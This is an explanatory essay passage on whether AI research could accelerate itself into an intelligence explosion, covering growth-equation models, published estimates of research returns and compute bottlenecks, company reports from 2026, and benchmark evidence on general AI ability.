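Even if Penrose's argument succeeded, machines could still do a great deal. Mathematicians could in principle rewrite almost every published proof in a standard formal language, and a computer can find any such proof by searching for long enough. The argument gives no reason to think that designing computers depends on seeing that Gödel's unprovable statements are true. If the brain did use some new physics, engineers might learn to use it too.

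Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith start from a different sense of complexity. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the body, that constantly changes and responds to its surroundings. They claim that nobody can write equations that predict how such a system will behave, and that data from its past won't represent its future. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that no computer can have general intelligence like ours.

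They may be right that nobody will ever predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday, because tiny errors in describing the person's brain could grow, as with the pendulum, until the forecast was useless. But an intelligent machine doesn't have to make such forecasts. A computer model of the atmosphere can produce a year of realistic weather even though it can't forecast the clouds a year from now. Similarly, a machine could behave as some capable person might, without matching anybody in particular. It might also solve a problem by a method quite unlike a brain's, as AlphaFold does.

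Their argument has also fared badly as a forecast. In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that computers could not pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a human character. The conversations lasted only five minutes, and Landgrebe and Smith could reply that this is a long way from mastering human conversation. But they would then need to explain why a machine that can pass as human for five minutes could not, in principle, do so for longer.

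Searle's Chinese room argument, which is sometimes grouped with these arguments, is about understanding rather than performance. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, and asked whether anything in the room *understands* Chinese. He stipulated that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he assumed the performance that Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith think impossible.

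The rulebook would also need rules general enough to deal with questions that its writers never thought of. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are about 10⁷⁴ strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but far too many are sensible for any book to list them all with their answers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about rulebooks of every kind, whether they consist of paper, silicon or nerve cells, and proposes to measure intelligence by how many independent outputs a system produces relative to the length of its description. A list of answers scores close to zero, because each new answer makes the list longer, while a short set of rules that handles endless new questions scores very high. On this measure, Searle's room could be highly intelligent whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. An engineer who asked it how to build a better computer would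 find its answers just as useful either way.

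## Models and records of whether AI research speeds itself up

An intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to speed up the design of the next. A better machine helps its designers, but it also leaves them with fewer easy improvements. Economists have long used a simple equation to weigh these two effects in research done by people, and several have applied it to AI.

### The growth equation

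The equation is about the efficiency of AI software, *A*, or how much useful work it gets out of a given computer. If *A* doubles, half the computing power is enough for the same result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. By that measure, *A* doubled between nine and ten times.

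The economist Charles Jones published the model behind the equation in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the growth. Economists usually assume a lower value, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results.
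- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that the same effort achieves.
- δ is a constant that sets the scale.

Suppose a fixed number of people do the research and β = 1. If the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months, the next takes 24 and the one after that 48. To keep doubling *A* every year, a company would have to keep hiring.

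Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. When *A* doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, or how much improvement a given increase in effort produces. If the ratio is above 1, growth accelerates and each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last. If it is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if it is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

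### Two worked cases

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 10.4 months. If λ is 0.7, each takes about 1.23 times as long, so the second takes about 14.8 months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
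| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 78 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 30 years |

With λ = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months. One of the equation's assumptions would fail long before then. After 60 doublings, *A* would be about a billion billion times its starting value and the next doubling would take about two hours, whereas training a large model from scratch takes months. Software also can't improve for ever, because a computer of fixed size can do only so much in an hour. The calculation is more useful for the early doublings, where a thousandfold improvement takes less than six years with λ = 1.2 and thirty years in the other case.

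A λ of 1.2 is also unusually high, since duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. Returns of 1.2 could instead come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Growth would still accelerate, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last, and the doubling times would sum to about 15 years. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on the ratio of λ to β, and how sharply it does so depends on the difference between them.

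### Bostrom's ratio and Chalmers's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described this relationship between effort and difficulty in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to being improved). In the growth equation, optimisation power corresponds to R^λ and recalcitrance to A^(β−1). The exponent is β−1 rather than β because Bostrom's ratio gives the absolute rate of change, whereas the equation gives the percentage rate.

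*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) worked through two versions of the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance. If optimisation power rises linearly with intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which Benthall took to be Bostrom's intelligence explosion. In the growth equation, this is only the borderline case, λ = β = 1, where intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the last.

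Benthall expected recalcitrance to rise because a system has limited ways to improve its predictions. On fixed hardware, it can calculate only so accurately and so quickly. It can't improve its starting assumptions just by thinking, and it has to get new data from the world. Like Drexler's argument about the arrangements of matter, this shows that self-improvement with fixed resources must end, but not when. If the best possible software would need a millionth of the computing power that today's software uses, efficiency could still double about twenty times.

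Chalmers's version, in his 2010 paper on the singularity, is the *proportionality thesis* that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers needs this to mean that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent can design a successor that is better by a similar proportion. If the machine merely does 10 per cent more design work, β is still open, and the next design problem may be 20 per cent harder. The thesis also describes improvement per generation, not per year, so it gives an explosion only if the generations don't take longer and longer.

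### Easy gains come first

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hanson attacked the stronger claim. He imagined an engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter. Its intelligence would explode if the job stayed equally hard each time, but designers normally make the easiest improvements first. He pointed out that average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had also made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because their design tasks had become harder.

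Max More added that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and that cognitive scientists have not used it to make people much smarter. He saw no reason why machines at the same level should do better. One possible reason they could is that AI researchers can copy and edit a program, which cognitive scientists cannot do with a brain.

The philosopher David Thorstad developed the case at greater length in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He stressed that good ideas are getting harder to find and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in computer chess. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which 400 extra points mean roughly ten times better odds of winning. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on whether we count rating points or odds. Economists avoid some of this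 trouble by measuring *A* as a saving in computing power, but they must then assume that a machine's research ability rises in step with *A*.

The best-known evidence that improvements get harder, often cited by sceptics, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). They estimated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over those four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. In the growth equation, this still implies returns to research of about 5. If chips had done their own design research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated steeply.

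Doubling the number of transistors did not double the amount of research, and returns to research look much lower in other fields. Bloom and colleagues calculated that research effort in the United States has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. At 2 per cent growth a year, income per person doubles in about 35 years, so each doubling of research effort yields only about 0.4 doublings of income.

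An intelligence explosion can still happen when improvements get harder to find, if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar observation about the past. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work at once and saved them from repeating old work, so progress could accelerate in calendar time even while each advance took more effort.

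### Estimates for AI software

We can estimate the returns, λ/β, from past growth. If *A* has grown at a steady rate, the rise in R^λ must have exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), so λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. For example, if software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the returns are 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, used records of this kind to argue that AI which automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns even without any new chips. Davidson later built a more detailed model with Tom Houlden. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the returns at 1.2, after adjusting the historical figures for limited computing power and for AI systems becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous. Tadepalli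 (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets these estimates beside his own and two others, by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
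| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All but one of these ranges include 1, so the historical record doesn't settle whether growth would accelerate. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which differ partly because they cover different stages of development and model sizes. If research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli assumes, the slowest estimate gives returns of about 0.5 and the fastest about 2.7.

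### Do experiments need more computers?

As research staff grew, so did the computing power they had for experiments. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would rise sharply but the stock of computers would not. This would hardly matter if good ideas could replace experiments, but if every idea needed a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

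*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when prices change. An elasticity above 1 means that each can largely stand in for the other, while one below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

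Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers and computers look like good substitutes. But the companies' best models also grew, and experiments at the scale of those models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

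The two results have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, as before. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of computers caps research effort, and growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. A fixed group of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

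Whitfill and Wu did not claim to know which version is right, and their data are limited. Lacking better figures, they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does not harm Whitfill and Wu's method if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

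Eth and Davidson argue that the bottleneck can ease because better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more and more experiments. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or from ones at a fixed level of performance, but not if they always have to test ideas at the scale of the newest and largest model, because a fixed stock of computers can complete only so many runs of that size in a year.

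A compromise is to give thinking and equipment fixed weights in research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this for technology in general. About 70 per cent of spending on research and development in the United States goes on labour, so the paper treats a 10 per cent increase in thinking as roughly a 7 per cent increase in research effort. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models would then fall from 1.89 to about 1.3, still enough for acceleration. But AI research uses more equipment than most research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With that share, Ho and Whitfill's estimate would fall to about 0.6, too low for acceleration.

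### Tasks that AI can't do

The models so far assume that AI does either all of the research or none of it. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the remaining ones limit the speed of research, much as waiting for computers did in Yudkowsky's example of sped-up researchers. When a project needs every task in fixed proportions, automating half of them can make it at most twice as fast, and automating nine tenths at most ten times as fast.

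*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, models an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks, including some that produce new ideas. In the model, growth accelerates only gradually over several decades, because people still do some essential tasks and improve much more slowly than machines. Jones and Tonetti call these slow tasks "weak links".

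Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, applied this approach to AI research itself. He objected that the standard equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore requires two things to improve fast enough for an explosion: *efficiency*, how much research a given computer can do on the tasks AI has mastered, and *capability*, the share of tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of AI researchers over more tasks.

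He assumes that people and AI can make up for a shortage in one task by doing more of another, though not easily. This raises the limits considerably. With half the tasks automated, research could go at most about six times as fast as with people alone, and with nine tenths automated, about 370 times. Research would approach these limits only as AI labour became unlimited.

Tadepalli measured capability with tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and reports the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. He calculated from the spread of task lengths in METR's set that each time the length AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the research work that people still have to do. The calculation assumes that the time a task takes a person determines whether AI can do it, and that 96 test tasks resemble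 the work of an AI company. Long tasks in real research may differ from short ones in other ways, such as having no clear measure of success.

Both conditions hold on Tadepalli's central figures, with returns above 1 for both capability (3.45) and efficiency (1.07). He also drew each uncertain number at random from its plausible range, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and for training new models, so it can't show that an explosion would happen despite those bottlenecks. Its more useful finding is that better data on the growth of efficiency would remove 45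 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than perfect knowledge of all the other inputs combined.

### Company records from 2026

By 2026 there was direct evidence of AI doing AI research, though most of it came from the companies that sell the systems. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising that work. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, and it published the totals but not the categories or their ratings.

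Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of its progress. The two findings could both be true, because slow tasks limit how much research speeds up when other tasks get faster. If every task were needed in fixed proportions, research would have gone at most 1.35 times as fast even if Claude had done 26 per cent of the work instantly and without supervision. Under Tadepalli's looser assumption, the limit is about 2.2 times.

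Other self-reported figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In another Anthropic document, staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. More code isn't necessarily more progress, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers were slower with AI than without it, although the tools have improved a great deal since.

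OpenAI's staff now use far more AI in their research. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart in which the company's median researcher used almost no AI in February and about $600 worth a day by late August. He guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers presumably find the AI useful, but the chart measures only how much they use, not how much faster they make discoveries.

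Measures of results have changed less. Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's scores on real research tasks had stayed flat. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. The news site The Decoder reported that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that each 1 per cent gain had taken roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. That adds up to about 5,600 hours. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve a version of the program that people had already refined heavily. AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far.

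*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. Similarly, when an AI company first uses agents to improve its software, it may get a burst of improvements that soon ends. Whether another burst follows depends on whether the first one helps the company build an agent that can make harder improvements, as a taller robot could reach higher apples.

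Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback is now. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The calculation has three steps:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1.
2. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
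3. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn triple research effort, which works out at roughly 15 per cent a point.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with Anthropic's own figures. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made the company's engineers four times as productive over that period, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. Research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. They thought even the fourfold figure was very likely too high, so they concluded that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining.

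The benefit per point is probably rising, though. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points may understate the value of the latest ones. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

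A paper published the same September was more urgent. Its more than twenty authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if those trends hold, the pace of AI progress would depend on the work that remained for people and on the supply of computers.

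### Slower growth and ceilings

Diminishing returns can put a ceiling on improvement or merely slow it down, and the two cases are easy to confuse. If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, with the gain halving every time, the machines will never be more than about 21 per cent better than at the start. If the gains are instead 10 per cent, then a half of 10, a third of 10, a quarter of 10, and so on, they also shrink towards nothing, but the machines will eventually pass any given level. It will take them more than 600 generations to become twice as good.

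In the growth equation, returns below 1 slow progress but never stop it. With λ = 0.7, *A* still rises a millionfold in about 270 years. Automation could shorten that time by greatly speeding up research at the start. Davidson and Houlden guess that AI able to replace all of a company's researchers would at first make software progress about eight times as fast. With that initial speedup, the thousandfold improvement that took 30 years in the worked case would take less than four, even though each doubling would take longer than the one before. AI might therefore become superhuman without an explosion in the economists' sense.

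The real limits on progress come from the parts of a system that the improvements can't change. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues give the more general example of a system that depends on two processes, each using half of the total computation. If AI can improve only one of them, cutting its computation almost to zero makes the whole system nearly twice as efficient, after which progress stops until somebody improves the other process. They expect such growth spurts to be common, because AI is better at some parts of the work than at others.

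Davidson and Houlden guessed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI took over the research, and their model makes the returns to further research fall to zero as software approaches that limit. They gave a probability of about 60 per cent that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that they would compress more than ten. These figures assume that AI has already automated all AI research and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

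Even if software improvements reach a limit on a fixed stock of computers, AI can still advance. More capable systems earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next systems more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback and the feedback from research can together make progress self-sustaining, even when neither would be enough alone. This would be slower than a software explosion, because people would have to build factories and power stations, and it would give people more opportunities to intervene.

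### After AI research is automated

AI research might also accelerate, and *A* rise sharply, with little effect on the wider economy for a while. AI may become extremely good at tasks a computer can check, such as making programs run faster, but improve slowly at work that depends on scarce data or human judgement.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) is instead about how long even very capable machines would take to build the technologies that people expect from them. It accepts as quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, but notes that writers often go straight from there to nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, and hardly ever estimate how hard these are to develop. More raised a similar doubt in 1998, writing that a very fast mind would still have to conduct experiments and wait for the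 results.

Epoch AI proposes that researchers pick a technology, specify the number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and estimate how long the work would take. Epoch could think of only one public example, a study of energy production by Damon Binder. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that its capacity could double within weeks. If that is right, some physical bottlenecks are much weaker than they look, but the result for solar panels is little evidence about molecular machines.

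Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind would invent by starting with an easier case, a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts. If these could build Drexler's assemblers within a few years, a billion more intelligent systems surely could too. If they would need fifty years, that estimate would still be useful, but it would not rule out more intelligent systems finding a faster way.

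## What tests of AI systems show about general ability

The economic models mostly assume that as an AI system improves, it also becomes a better researcher. Sceptics often make two predictions that would limit this. One is that AI ability won't generalise, so developers will have to build each skill separately. The other is that AI will stall near the human level, perhaps because it learns mostly from what people have written. AI systems have now taken enough tests to check both predictions, at least for tasks that people know how to mark.

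### Finding a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman suggested that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together because of a general factor, *g*. To look for such a factor, researchers give many subjects the same tests and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. They then put the tests on a common scale and find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among the subjects.

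If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five tests, the share is 60 per cent if *r* is 0.5 and 92 per cent if *r* is 0.9. If the tests are unrelated, it is 20 per cent, the same as any single test contributes. A large common factor therefore means that the tests are correlated, whatever the cause.

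Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores, while in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower abilities, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. They noted that none of their tests covered spatial ability, and that a narrow set of tests could inflate the general factor.

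Other studies have mostly agreed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, but studied only 29 models. Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.68 even between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and programming.

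A model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at programming and at questions about science. This is evidence against the view that AI skills develop independently of one another, but it doesn't explain why they improve together.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this agreement to place models on one scale, even if they have never taken the same tests. For each test it fits a curve of this form:

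expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and an *s* of 0.2. A model at 140 should score about 12 per cent, one at 150 should score 50, one at 160 about 88, and one at 170 about 98. Another ten points of ability would add less than two percentage points. Scores on any single test therefore level off near the top even if AI keeps improving at the same rate, and a reader who looks only at that test may wrongly conclude that AI has stopped improving.

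The index avoids this as long as people keep adding harder tests. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI dates a sharp acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Since GPT-5, the best score has risen by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives for the period since 2024. Progress shows no sign of stalling and no clear sign of accelerating further. A later copy of Epoch AI's tables has a best score of 173.

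Epoch AI set the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the scale has no human score. To find out whether AI has passed people, we have to look at tests that people have also taken.

### One ability, or many bought together?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single component accounts for about half the variation in a large collection of scores. The article describes two worlds in which this could happen, and the scores would look much the same in both. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be worked on separately, but customers want all of them and developers can afford to improve them all at once.

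The contingent world could easily produce a common factor. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every month. A model's score on each skill is the average for its release date plus independent luck. If the averages have a standard deviation of 20 points across the models and luck has one of 10, the correlation between the two scores is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8. If all the models came out within a few months, so that the standard deviation of the averages is only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.2.

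Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this explanation by subtracting the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five tests. The common factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so release dates explain only a modest part of the common factor. Shared training may explain more, because developers train their models on much the same text from the internet and know which tests customers will look at. A developer with more computers can also make a model better at many things at once. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's size and its general score.

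Krakauer also argued that the common factor is breaking up as models specialise. In his data it accounts for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledged that four models are too few to confirm anything. He also found that once he removed the common factor, what remained of the scores on the five tests had an average correlation of −0.24, and he took this as a sign of underlying specialisation. But his method nearly guarantees that result, because his factor weights the tests almost equally. What remains of each score is therefore roughly its distance from that model's average. A model's five distances must add up to about zero, so if they vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25.

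Better evidence of separate abilities comes from the second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them are versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the gains apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics. The figures in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* show how much two nearly equal totals can conceal:

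| | Claude Opus 4.5 | An OpenAI model from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 152 | 151 |
| Chess puzzles | 14% | 48% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (corrected) | 5% | 20% |

The real world is probably somewhere between the two. For an intelligence explosion, the main difference is cost. In the contingent world, AI can still become superhuman at everything developers choose to work on, but they have to pay to train each skill and may struggle where good training examples are scarce. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this cost to favour specialised systems over general ones. So far, a few general models have led on most kinds of test, although companies also sell versions for particular work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes one, GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

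### Tests designed to resist AI

François Chollet, who argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible, designed some of the best-known tests of whether AI can cope with the unfamiliar. In his original ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, describes the first two versions as measures of passive reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a series of small interactive games without instructions, in which an AI agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. An agent that needs many more moves than they do gets only part of the credit, so a low score can reflect inefficient play as well as failure.

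The best score at release was 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The same model got both scores, but with different software around it. This software, called a harness, shows the model each screen, passes its moves to the game and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. The model got the higher score with features that OpenAI had designed to manage its context, the text it can see. Managing context can matter a great deal in a long game, because a model that can no longer see its first fifty moves may have to relearn the rules.

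The 62.7 per cent score is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models, because they had no such help. The higher score seems more relevant to whether AI can do the task at all, since a company using Astra will normally add whatever support software suits it. But 99.9 per cent doesn't mean that Astra is generally as intelligent as a person, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that. Developers can build thousands of similar games for practice, so a system that does well may have learned how such games tend to work, rather than how to learn quickly in every setting. Two months earlier, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced another test, a board game called EBR-bench, on which AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience.

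The problems in FrontierMath are hard, whereas those in ARC-AGI-3 are merely unfamiliar. Epoch AI asked mathematicians for original, unpublished problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. When it appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

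The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. An incorrect answer key can cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so the early scores may have been slightly too low. This can't account for much of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scores only 5 per cent on the corrected version too. A more serious doubt is that OpenAI helped to pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, although Epoch AI withholds some.

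Familiarity with the material can greatly raise an AI system's test score. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the technology company noze, reports that Astra's score on one cybersecurity test dropped from 100 to 39 per cent when the testers rebuilt the test without historical vulnerabilities. Even 39 per cent may be impressive, but the drop is a good reason to be suspicious of perfect scores.

Of these two results, FrontierMath is the stronger evidence against the prediction that AI will stall near the human level. Its Tier 4 problems cover many fields, and probably no single mathematician could solve them all. There may still be a barrier above the level of these tests, but the scores give no sign of one at the human level.

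### Long tasks and reliability

Most tests take a person minutes or hours, while research projects take months. METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli used in his model of AI research, is meant to measure how long a task an AI can complete. METR fits a curve to an AI's successes and failures on software tasks that take people different lengths of time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

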